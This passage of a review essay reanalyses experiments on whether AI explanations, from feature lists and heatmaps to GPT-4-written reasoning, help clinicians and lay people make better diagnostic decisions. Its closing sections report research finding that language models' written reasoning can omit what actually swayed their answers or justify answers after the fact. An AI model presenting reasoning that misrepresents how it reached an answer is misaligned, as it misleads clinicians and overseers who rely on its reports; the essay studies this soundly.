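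The experiment suggests that a simple warning could help clinicians. Software could state beside a list of contributions that the list does not show what would happen if a value changed. However, nobody in these experiments was making a medical decision, and a doctor on a night shift might not read the warning.

### Better decisions without better reported understanding

If people misread explanations this often, it might be better to tell them how reliable the AI is for the case in front of them. Wang et al. (2026) recommend this for clinical software in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, drawing on a study of 272 people. Information about the AI's performance on similar past cases improved participants' decisions, although they did not report understanding the system any better. Wang et al. infer that people learn when to rely on an AI through exposure to it rather than through explanation.

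*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) appears to be an earlier, more detailed report of the same study. In its non-medical task, online participants read a table of facts about a person in California, such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000. The AI was right in about 80% of cases.

To find out where the AI was reliable, the team trained a second model to predict the AI's mistakes. This model was a decision tree, which sorts cases into groups using a series of questions. For each case, participants in one arm of the study saw how often the AI had been right about people in the same group. Participants in another arm saw the AI's confidence score, which came from the share of its internal votes that supported the answer.

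The table gives each group's accuracy over 40 decisions and its odds of following wrong advice relative to people who saw only the AI's answer. The team chose the AI's eight errors so that the reliability information was misleadingly high for four and suitably low for the other four.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Odds of following wrong advice when the information was misleadingly high | Odds when it was suitably low |
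|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | |
| AI answer only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Answer and confidence score | 82.5% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Answer and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Showing people either the AI's confidence scores or its accuracy on similar cases significantly improved their decisions compared with no AI, but by fewer than two correct answers in 40. Both groups also scored slightly higher than the AI's 80%, which would count as complementarity if the difference is real. Telling people only the AI's overall accuracy had no significant effect on their decisions.

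Behzad and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong but confident, seeing similar-case accuracy made people more likely to follow the wrong advice than seeing only the AI's answer. This does not support Wang's claim that similar-case accuracy was especially valuable in those cases. The confidence score misled people more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from cases in which the AI was right, where similar-case accuracy and the confidence score each roughly doubled the odds that people would follow its advice.

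The claim about understanding is also weaker than it sounds, because it is based on participants' ratings of statements such as "I am confident that I know how the AI makes its suggestions". Such ratings tracked performance poorly in the experiment with heatmaps, so finding no difference in them is little evidence about what people had learned. Nobody asked participants to predict the AI's answers for new cases. Exposure to the AI also can't explain why two groups did better, because all the groups with AI had the same practice and learned after every decision whether they had been right.

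Still, these participants improved without any information about how the AI reached its answers, which is evidence against the idea that good decisions always require it. They became better at judging when an output is likely to be inadequate, one of the abilities that Speith and colleagues count as understanding. *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations* (Cabitza and Parimbelli, 2026) proposes building clinical software around this ability, with calibrated confidence scores, relevant reference cases, and alerts for patients who differ from those in the training data. A score is calibrated if, for example, the AI is right in 70% of the cases it scores at 70%.

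Choosing between showing people an AI's predicted probabilities and showing them explanations can involve a trade-off. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its predicted probabilities found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those who saw explanations from a language model. But they agreed with correct predictions less often (75.8% compared with 84.2%). There was no statistical evidence that either addition improved accuracy beyond what the AI's answer alone achieved.

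The doctor on the surgical ward could use a figure for similar cases, such as the 8% risk among patients who looked well, without knowing how the model calculated its score. But if most of those patients had blood cultures because someone suspected an infection, even 8% could be too high for her patient, whose culture was routine. She would have to know that the culture order had raised the score to discover that.

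## Experiments with clinicians using heatmaps, examples and feature lists

Clinicians know things about patients and medical images that laypeople don't, so an explanation may help them catch errors that a lay participant would miss. Researchers can show this only by comparing explained advice with the same advice unexplained. If they compare it with no AI at all, the result combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation.

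AI predictions without explanations often help clinicians less than one might expect. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated a prediction as independent of their own reading, although the same shadow can mislead both the radiologist and the AI. *Calibrating Reliance* describes simulations in which over 300 medical professionals made a diagnosis and then saw the AI's. The advice raised accuracy by 2 percentage points, and ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice. An explanation could therefore improve decisions just by persuading clinicians to follow the AI more often, even if it did not help them tell good advice from bad.

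### Insulin doses

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. A clinician who clicks on the recommendation sees the ten items that contributed most to it, such as yesterday's blood glucose, and whether each one raised or lowered the dose. The explanation method extends the idea behind SHAP to pairs of inputs, because a rise in glucose means something different if the last dose was unusually small.

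Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients, first on their own, then with the model's dose, then with the dose and the list. Four had one to three years of experience and the other four had more. A panel of three endocrinologists set the reference doses. A dose counted as agreeing with the panel's if it changed the previous dose in the same direction and came within 20%.

| | No AI | AI dose | AI dose and explanation |
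|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Doses that agreed with the panel's | | 81.9% | 84.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

He and colleagues conclude that the plain recommendation contributed little and that explanations may sometimes be indispensable, because clinicians did significantly better than with no AI when the advice was explained, but not when it was plain. However, adding the recommended dose reduced the error by 0.13 units and adding the explanation reduced it by another 0.12, and neither step was significant by itself. The results fit equally well with the recommendation and the explanation helping by about the same amount.

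The explained advice also always came last, after the clinicians had seen each patient twice. At least a week passed between rounds and nobody told them that the cases were repeats, but they may still have improved with practice. The less experienced clinicians accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. The senior ones became more confident while their accuracy hardly changed, which is not obviously a benefit.

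In a fourth condition, He and colleagues tested faulty explanations on ten cases. Without the clinicians' knowledge, they shuffled the contributions so that each was attached to the wrong item, and experts checked that none of the results could make medical sense. The benefit of the explanations shrank or turned into harm, especially among junior clinicians. But the score used to measure benefit combines accuracy and confidence, so part of the loss could be a drop in confidence, which would be reasonable when an explanation makes no sense.

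It is less clear whether the good explanations were correct. The software looks for a set of contributions that reproduces the model's behaviour, and the team added penalties for contributions that contradict medical knowledge. In simplified form, it minimises

mismatch with the model + λ × violations of medical rules

where a larger λ gives the rules more weight. In one case, a patient's lunchtime dose had been cut from 6 units to 3, and his glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation said that this combination lowered the recommended dose. The experts considered this wrong, since the patient seemed to need more insulin, and with the penalties the explanation said that the combination raised the dose.

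The model was the same in both versions. If it did lower the dose for this reason, the first explanation correctly revealed a flaw and the second concealed it. Endocrinologists judged 74.3% of the items entirely right after the change, up from 52.5%. He and colleagues call this "absolute correctness", but agreement with medical experts measures plausibility. The experiment suggests that plausible explanations can help junior clinicians use a fairly accurate model, but it doesn't show that the same explanations would help them notice when the model is wrong.

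### The age of a foetus

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, Oxford, 2025) tested explanations by example. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated how far along a pregnancy was from a single ultrasound image of the foetus's head. They normally do this by measuring the head and consulting a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye. A prototype model gave its estimate as a range of about two weeks. Its explanation used a few heatmaps and image parts from earlier scans to show which parts of the head looked like parts of other heads of known age.

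The clinicians judged the same 65 images three times, at least a day apart. Seeing the model's estimate significantly reduced their average error, from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding the explanation reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further improvement was not significant. Even with this help, the clinicians were less accurate on average than the model alone, whose error was 9.4 days, and most of them would have done better to copy its answers.

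The average improvement was small, but the effect varied widely between clinicians. The table shows how much the explanations changed each clinician's error, for seven of the ten, and summarizes what each wrote about the explanations.

| Change in average error | Comment |
|---|---|
| 7.1 days better | Seeing where the model looked improved my trust and understanding. |
| 7.1 days better | They suggested where to look, but were sometimes completely off. |
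| 2.8 days better | Some referred to quite different stages of pregnancy, and I couldn't see why. |
| 0.2 days better | The heatmaps and boxes were very confusing. |
| 0.4 days worse | If the algorithm is proven accurate, I need no further explanation. |
| 4.4 days worse | They made me lose interest in the algorithm's opinion. |
| 4.6 days worse | It was interesting to see how the AI reached its conclusion. |

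Several of these changes seem to reflect how often people followed the model. The first clinician in the table went from agreeing with it on 49% of images to 98%, while the one who lost interest went from 97% to 69%. Since the model was more accurate than the clinicians, following it more often was bound to help on average. The clinician who would settle for proof of accuracy, a fair statement of the Validation View, agreed with the model every time in both rounds, so the explanations had almost nothing to change. The second clinician is an exception, improving by 7.1 days while agreement with the model rose only slightly, from 29% of images to 37%.

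Clinicians who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to reduce their error more (correlation 0.74). Nicolson and colleagues take this to mean that people knew whether the explanations were helping them. They contrast it with earlier research in which ratings of usefulness did not predict how much explanations influenced doctors' prescriptions. But the last clinician in the table found the explanations interesting and still got worse. Nothing recorded beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit, though ten people are too few to rule out a moderate link.

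Some of the variation may also be unrelated to the explanations. People who judge the same image twice often give different answers, and the experiment did not repeat the round with the plain estimate to measure how large these fluctuations are. They could easily explain a change of one day, but are much less likely to explain a doubling of someone's agreement with the model.

The clinicians' confidence rose slightly with the explanations, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, but their trust in the model did not. Their average willingness to use such software in their own practice fell from 4.3 at the start of the study to 3.5 at the end. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the explanations clashed with how clinicians estimate age themselves.

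### Explanations that point to a visible sign

A sonographer can check little when an explanation shows that one patch of skull resembles another, but other explanations point to something clinicians already know how to recognise. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) used a network that names an established visual sign of melanoma or of a harmless mole and marks where it appears on the lesion. They asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 magnified images each, half of them melanomas. The dermatologists saw only the network's diagnosis in the first phase, and the diagnosis with its explanation in the second.

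The dermatologists' accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with the explanation added, a significant difference. The network reached 86.5% on its test images. There was no phase without AI, so the experiment can't show how much the diagnosis itself helped, but it isolates the effect of adding the explanation better than a comparison with unaided doctors would. The gain was modest, averaging less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. With the explanation, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Each dermatologist's accuracy was based on only 16 images, so one changed diagnosis was enough to count as improving or getting worse.

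Chanda and colleagues had found a smaller, non-significant gain in an earlier study. They suggest that dermatologists in that study had more to do because they also rated their confidence and trust for every lesion. The older software showed every sign it detected, including those it was unsure of, while the new version showed only the most certain one. This explanation is reasonable, but the network had also improved, and nobody has tested these changes separately.

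The network produces its diagnosis and its visual signs as separate outputs, so the explanation could be wrong about what led to the diagnosis. A dermatologist can still check whether a displayed sign is present at the marked spot. As in evaluative AI, the benefit may come from evidence about the patient rather than from understanding the network.

The team also tracked the dermatologists' eyes. With explanations, their gaze came to rest 16.7 times per image when they agreed with the network and 22.7 times when they disagreed. Without explanations, the figures were 14.2 and 19.6. Spillner and colleagues saw the same pattern in laypeople's decision times, which is another reason to doubt that explanations prevent false confirmation. The dermatologists also disagreed with the network slightly less often with explanations, in 95 of 753 diagnoses compared with 109 without, so some of the gain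 may again have come from following the network more.

In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) report a larger experiment on detecting bleeding inside the skull. Each of 125 participants from ten countries read 50 head CT scans three times: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. Unlike the other teams, they randomised the order, so practice should not favour any condition. Predictions with annotations reduced underreliance and improved performance and confidence, particularly for the harder scans that showed a bleed.

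*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 novices, and the AI diagnosed 80% of the scans correctly. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). For example, if unaided readers diagnosed 80% of scans correctly, their odds would rise from 4 to about 7.4, or 88% accuracy.

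The odds ratio compares explained advice with no AI, so it combines the effect of the prediction with any effect of the annotations. It also covers only the cases in which the AI was right. Readers cannot tell from it whether the annotations added anything to the prediction, or what effect they had when the AI was wrong.

Gaube and colleagues conclude that underreliance did more harm than overreliance. An AI that is correct on 40 of 50 scans gives readers 40 chances to reject good advice and only 10 to follow bad advice. If they made both mistakes at the same rate, underreliance would cause four times as many wrong diagnoses. Overreliance might therefore do more harm at hospitals with a less accurate AI, even if their clinicians behaved in the same way.

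### When the advice is wrong

Wrong AI advice can greatly reduce clinicians' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An explanation that reliably exposed such errors would be valuable even if it had no other benefit.

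In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps could keep clinicians from being misled by a biased model. Hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. Predictions from a systematically biased model made them less accurate, and adding heatmaps did not significantly reduce the harm. To benefit from a heatmap here, a clinician must notice that it highlights an irrelevant part of the X-ray and then conclude that the prediction is unreliable, and could fail at either step.

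Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' treatment decisions worse. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test of the same danger in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and Grad-CAM heatmaps. Without telling them, the investigators had moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. According to the article's headline, AI can make an error more persuasive, though six readers are too few to show by how much. The investigators had chosen the altered ratings themselves, so no heatmap could correctly show what in the image had led to them, but a heatmap that coloured a suspicious area might still have seemed to justify them.

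The format of an explanation may affect this risk. A 2024 study, described in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), compared local explanations, which highlight part of the image, with global ones, which show similar images from earlier cases. When the AI was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the AI was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones.

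Local explanations scored 7.5 points higher than the other kind when the AI was right and 2.5 points lower when it was wrong, so they would give better results overall with any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time. But these figures do not show whether either kind was better than no explanation. According to Yi, one of the senior authors, physicians tended to trust the AI's diagnosis more quickly with local explanations, whether or not it was right. This seems to reflect more reliance on the AI in general rather than better judgement about when to rely on it.

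When explanations don't expose a faulty model, clinicians may also fail to discover the fault from their patients' outcomes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with practising physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. An AI labelled fictitious patients as either highly or only slightly sensitive to a treatment. The physicians gave the treatment to a series of patients and saw the results. Both groups were equally sensitive, but the physicians struggled to learn that the labels were wrong. The study did not test whether explanations would have helped. Its results suggest that hospitals should not rely on doctors to discover a faulty model through experience, and that someone should systematically compare the model's outputs with patients' outcomes.

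### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that only some of the explanations gave clinicians something they could check. A doctor can look up yesterday's glucose in the patient's record, a dermatologist can look for the sign on the lesion, and a radiologist can examine the marked part of a brain scan for blood. The sonographers could not do this, because they work with measurements and anatomical landmarks, and none had used heatmaps to analyse images before. One complained that the highlighted areas were sometimes full of artefacts where the naked eye could see nothing.

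This fits the results reasonably well, but the experiments differ in nearly every other respect. In the foetal age study, the prediction itself was unusually likely to help, because the clinicians had never trained for the task and the model was far better at it. In the melanoma study, the network scored only a few points higher than the dermatologists. A sensible test would use the same clinicians, images and model, and vary only whether the explanation names something the clinicians can verify.

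Expertise has no consistent effect on how much explanations help clinicians. Junior clinicians gained most in the insulin study. In research on chest X-rays that Nicolson and colleagues cite, explanations helped physicians who were not specialists in the task but not those who were. Chanda and colleagues first found that dermatologists who examined magnified images of skin more regularly gained more, but in a later study they measured experience by years as a dermatologist and found no link with benefit. Experts may have less to gain because they already know what the explanation tells them, but they are also better able to spot an explanation that makes no sense. Which effect is larger probably depends on how often the AI is wrong.

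Small samples make all these comparisons uncertain. The insulin study collected several hundred doses in each of its three main conditions, but they came from only eight clinicians, whose individual habits affect every dose they choose. Adding clinicians would reduce this uncertainty more than adding patients would. The individual results from Oxford imply a 95% confidence interval for the average effect of the explanations from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, which includes both a substantial benefit and a small harm. If other clinicians vary as much as these ten did, a study would need about 80 of them to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an average improvement of 1.4 days.

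## Experiments with explanations written by language models

Language models can explain a diagnosis in ordinary sentences, so clinicians don't have to interpret a coloured image or a list of contributions. Two trials from 2026 tested whether such explanations improve decisions, and their results seem to conflict. In one, primary care physicians diagnosing skin conditions gained less from an AI diagnosis with a written explanation than from the AI diagnosis alone. In the other, radiologists diagnosing CT and MRI cases did best with a written explanation.

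### Skin images and lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways to present an AI's diagnosis of a skin image. Participants saw the diagnosis with only a confidence figure, or with a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images or a short explanation written by GPT-4V, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in August 2026. The figures here come from the preprint. They match those DHInsights gives in its report on the published article, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), where the two overlap, but the report omits the gain of 8.6 points in the table below.

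The 623 lay participants judged whether each of 12 images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI classified 10 of the 12 correctly for every participant. Participants were right 69.7% of the time without the AI and 75.8% of the time with it. Nearly all of the improvement came from mistaking fewer harmless moles for melanoma. The table shows how each format changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

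| Format | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prediction | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Adding a text explanation to the AI's prediction made the gain about 1.6 times as large when the AI was right and the loss about 1.4 times as large when it was wrong. This is roughly what would happen if the explanations made people follow the AI more often without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

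Whether text helps on average then depends on how often the AI is right. Relative to the bare prediction, text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 when it was wrong. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, the average effect in points is

4.8p − 6.5(1 − p)

This is zero when p = 6.5/11.3, or about 58%. The AI in the trial was right 83% of the time, so text did about 3 points better. If the AI were right in 950 of 1,000 cases, text would prevent about 46 errors and add about 3.

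The calculation assumes that the two effects stay the same however accurate the AI is, which is doubtful, because people who rarely see an AI make mistakes may follow it more readily. It also counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. The estimates are imprecise too. The difference between text and the bare prediction was not significant when the AI was right (p = 0.183) or when it was wrong (p = 0.108). The difference between these two effects was significant (p = 0.032), so the trial supports the claim that the effect of text depends on whether the AI is right, but the true break-even point could be far from 58%.

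Three dermatologists rated how well each explanation fitted the image and how informative it was. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people gained over 11 points more with text than with heatmaps. When the AI was wrong but the explanation was good, they did 12 points worse with text than with heatmaps. In one case, the AI labelled an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, and the explanation cited its mismatched halves. Participants had just learned in a tutorial that asymmetry is a warning sign, so the explanation seemed to confirm the wrong answer. GPT-4V rarely invented signs, but it often cited ones that were unclear or only partly present.

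### Physicians' resistance to wrong advice

The 153 primary care physicians in the trial had a much harder task. They saw images of various skin conditions and typed their three most likely diagnoses. Without the AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. The bare prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points and text by 17.7, the smallest gain of the four formats. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. This is true of the averages, but text and the bare prediction did not differ significantly (p = 0.268), and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points worse with text to 4.4 points better.

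Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy in any format. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, which allows physicians to check an explanation against what they already know, but the physicians' accuracy started at 11.5% and had little room to fall. Lay people who saw text lost about 30% of their starting accuracy when the AI was wrong (21.1 of 69.7 points). The same proportional loss would have lowered physicians' accuracy by 3.5 points. About 38 physicians saw text, with two or three wrong predictions each, so that drop would be about 3 answers out of 96, which the trial could easily have missed. Some overreliance would also leave accuracy unchanged, such as when a physician replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

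Xu and colleagues also gave the task to 320 medical students and found that a higher proportion of them than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning that they gave right answers only on images where the AI was right. Someone who ignored the AI could easily fit most of that description. At 11.5% accuracy, about 74% of physicians would give wrong answers on all of the two or three images where the AI was wrong, even if it had no influence on them. Less skilled participants would miss all of these images more often, so the students' higher rate may partly reflect weaker knowledge of dermatology. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice.

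In the one result that favours text, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better when they had written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08). An explanation that helps a physician recognise when her diagnosis is likely to be right has some epistemic value, even if it doesn't make her right more often.

### Who decides first

Xu and colleagues also varied the order of decisions. Some participants made a diagnosis, saw the AI's output and then decided again. Others saw the output first and then reconsidered with the output hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. It differed by 0.5 points among lay people and 2 points among physicians, and neither difference was significant.

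More participants were deferential when they saw the AI's output first. The increase averaged 8.4 percentage points among lay people, which was not significant, and reached 19 points among physicians shown text. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* takes this as a sign that doctors' ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first. But the trial divided 153 physicians among eight groups of about 19, so the 19-point increase amounts to about four people.

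Order could affect deference without affecting accuracy because the AI was usually right, and following it more often gained about as much accuracy as it lost. The results therefore only weakly support cognitive forcing, although the researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another 2026 trial, by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Clinicians working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

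### Radiologists with step-by-step text

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 radiologists in the United States. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a ranked list of five diagnoses with a reason for each.

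| Format | Cases in which the AI's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Right diagnoses they accepted | Wrong diagnoses they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |

Some cells show a range because acceptance depended on whether the explanation contained medical errors. Errors in step-by-step reasoning made little difference. Radiologists accepted 94% of correct diagnoses when the reasoning contained an error and 91% when it did not.

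The group shown step-by-step reasoning did 7.2 points better than the group shown only the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors. The acceptance rates don't support this, since the two groups accepted wrong diagnoses about equally often. Step-by-step reasoning looks better at exposing errors only when compared with the ranked list, because the group shown that list usually accepted the first diagnosis when it was wrong.

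Like evaluative AI, the ranked list gives reasons for several hypotheses, but its order also indicates which one to prefer. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can seem complete, so radiologists stop thinking of other possibilities.

### How much of the advantage came from better advice

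Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed some of its diagnoses, so the step-by-step group received 16 correct diagnoses and the group shown only the diagnosis received 15. This could account for a large part of the 7.2 points.

Weighted by the number of cases, radiologists accepted about 92% of right diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 89% with the bare diagnosis. The first group received 16 right diagnoses and the second 15, so these gave each radiologist an average of 14.8 and 13.3 correct answers, respectively. The difference of about 1.5 answers in 20 is as large as the whole advantage of step-by-step reasoning. If both groups had received 15 right diagnoses, the same acceptance rates would have produced a difference of only about 0.5 answers, or 2.6 percentage points. This overcorrects somewhat, because some radiologists would have solved the extra case despite wrong advice.

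Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this confound in two ways. They first controlled statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct answer were still about 1.65 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the bare diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.49). If radiologists were right in 80% of cases with the bare diagnosis, this would raise their accuracy to 87%. The adjustment makes it less likely that better advice explains the whole difference. But it assumes that correct advice helps equally in every format, and the data include very few cases in which one format was right and the other wrong.

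They then kept only the cases in which the AI's diagnosis and explanation were either right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Eight cases remained, judging by the percentages they report. Accuracy was 94% with step-by-step reasoning, 90% with the bare diagnosis, 96% with the ranked list and 78% without AI. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. Restricting the cases removes the confound but leaves too few to rule out a modest benefit. With accuracy this high, the advice was probably right in nearly all eight, so we can learn little from them about whether reasoning helps when the AI is wrong.

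The advantage over the bare diagnosis was also significant only at the 10% level when the team controlled for the radiologists' experience and similar characteristics, and it shrank to 2.5 points when they controlled for decision time and the length of the outputs and answers. The second adjustment may remove part of the real effect, because a useful explanation needs words and takes time to read. The bare diagnosis averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief reason, so a diagnosis with no explanation at all might have helped less.

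The results suggest that step-by-step explanations had a modest benefit, mainly because radiologists accepted correct diagnoses more often. Radiologists and GPT-4 showed no complementarity, since GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists.

### Why the trials seem to conflict

The two trials' confidence intervals for the benefit of text explanations over the bare prediction overlap slightly. The skin trial's interval for physicians reaches as high as 4.4 points, and the radiology trial's reaches as low as 0.3. The data are consistent with a small benefit in both trials, but also with a real difference between them.

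There are good reasons to expect a difference. The primary care physicians were working outside their specialty, while radiologists could check a sentence about a mass in the eye socket against the scan. Dermatologists could do much the same with the visual signs that Chanda and colleagues showed them. The texts also differed. GPT-4V wrote a few bullet points about an image, whereas GPT-4 wrote about 190 words that also drew on the patient's history.

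An earlier experiment, *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), compared text explanations with heatmaps for the same AI. It asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge the AI's findings on 80 chest X-rays each, 20 with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with text and 20 with both. The AI was right about 70% of the X-rays. Averaged over all cases, participants did about equally well with each format. When the AI was wrong, they were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate with text than with text and heatmaps together.

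Participants nevertheless liked text best. They also estimated that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the underlying system was the same. Preference was therefore a poor guide to safety. In the radiology trial, participants rated all the formats about equally helpful, so their ratings would not have helped anyone choose between them either.

Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate each explanation's medical accuracy, which is separate from whether it correctly reports what drove the model. When the AI was wrong but the text was mostly accurate, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation. Text can be mostly accurate if, for example, it describes a real shadow on the lung but attributes it to the wrong disease. The well-rated explanations of wrong skin diagnoses similarly misled lay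 people.

With text and a heatmap combined, participants were 6.3 points more accurate than without an explanation when right findings had medically good explanations and wrong findings had poor ones. But a hospital could not select such cases in advance, because it would have to know which findings were wrong. Improving the medical quality of every explanation might even make wrong findings harder to reject.

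### Whether written reasoning reports what produced the answer

None of these experiments tested whether the text correctly reported what drove the AI's output. In the skin trial, a separate network made each diagnosis, and GPT-4V was asked to explain it from only the image and the diagnosis. GPT-4V therefore had no information about how the network had reached its answer. If the network had relied on a ruler lying beside the mole, GPT-4V would probably still have written about the mole's colour and border. The trial tested the effect of plausible medical reasons rather than the effect of information about the model.

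In the radiology trial, GPT-4 produced both the diagnosis and the reasoning, so the two could at least have been connected. But a language model computes each small piece of text from the text before it, so reasoning written after an answer can justify the answer but cannot have influenced it. In the example that Spitzer and colleagues print, the step-by-step text begins with the diagnosis, a melanoma of the eye that has spread, and then lists findings in its favour. Under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", it mentions that the patient's eye was removed partly to obtain tissue. A careful radiologist could notice that the case description gives no result from that tissue, but she could not learn from the list how GPT-4 had arrived at its diagnosis.

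Reasoning written before an answer may still have little influence on it, because the model can derive the answer from the case itself and generate steps that fit. One way to test for this is to add information that might sway the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Suppose the emergency physician describes a breathless patient to a language model and adds that a colleague suspects pneumonia. If the remark changes the model's answer to pneumonia, but the reasoning mentions only a fever and a cough, the reasoning has omitted something that affected the answer.

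*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) summarises evidence that models' explanations can misrepresent how they reached their answers. Turpin and colleagues (2023) steered models' answers with biasing features that the explanations never mentioned. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found that models also justified answers after the fact when given realistic prompts with no planted bias, at rates that varied widely between models.

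Researchers can also alter the model's reasoning. *MamaReason* (2026) mentions a test by Lanham and colleagues that cuts the reasoning short and asks the model for an answer immediately. If the answer is the same after two steps as after ten, the last eight probably contributed little. Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on medical questions, removing one step at a time and counting a step as a cause only if its removal changed the answer. This method can miss real causes. If a fever and a high white cell count would each be enough for a diagnosis, removing either one changes nothing, even if the model used both.

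*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested language models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It concludes that accuracy, consistent answers and agreement between models are all misleading signs of correct reasoning.

However, omitting an influence does not always make reasoning false. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a paper arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a planted hint. For example, the colleague's remark might lead the model to give more weight to the fever and cough, which might then determine the answer. The reasoning would be incomplete but not wrong, though the physician would still want to know about the remark before counting the AI as a second opinion.

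Models that read images need further tests. If researchers alter a model's written reasoning and its answer changes, the model may have been using that reasoning, or it may follow any text it is given. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish the two for medical images, and notes that earlier tests dealt only with text.

### Newer models

Both 2026 trials used models from the GPT-4 generation, which are now well behind the best available. Written explanations would do better in the break-even calculation with a more accurate model, because people would have fewer wrong answers to follow. But the model's remaining errors might come with more convincing reasons, and the loss from each could exceed 6.5 points. The more recent *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) names both a benefit and a harm in its title.

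A new trial could avoid the confound in the radiology experiment by generating each diagnosis once and showing it to one group with the reasoning and to another without it. The trial could also include cases where a planted influence had changed the AI's answer, and compare reasoning that mentions the influence with reasoning that omits it. This comparison would test whether clinicians make better decisions when the reasoning correctly reports what produced the answer.

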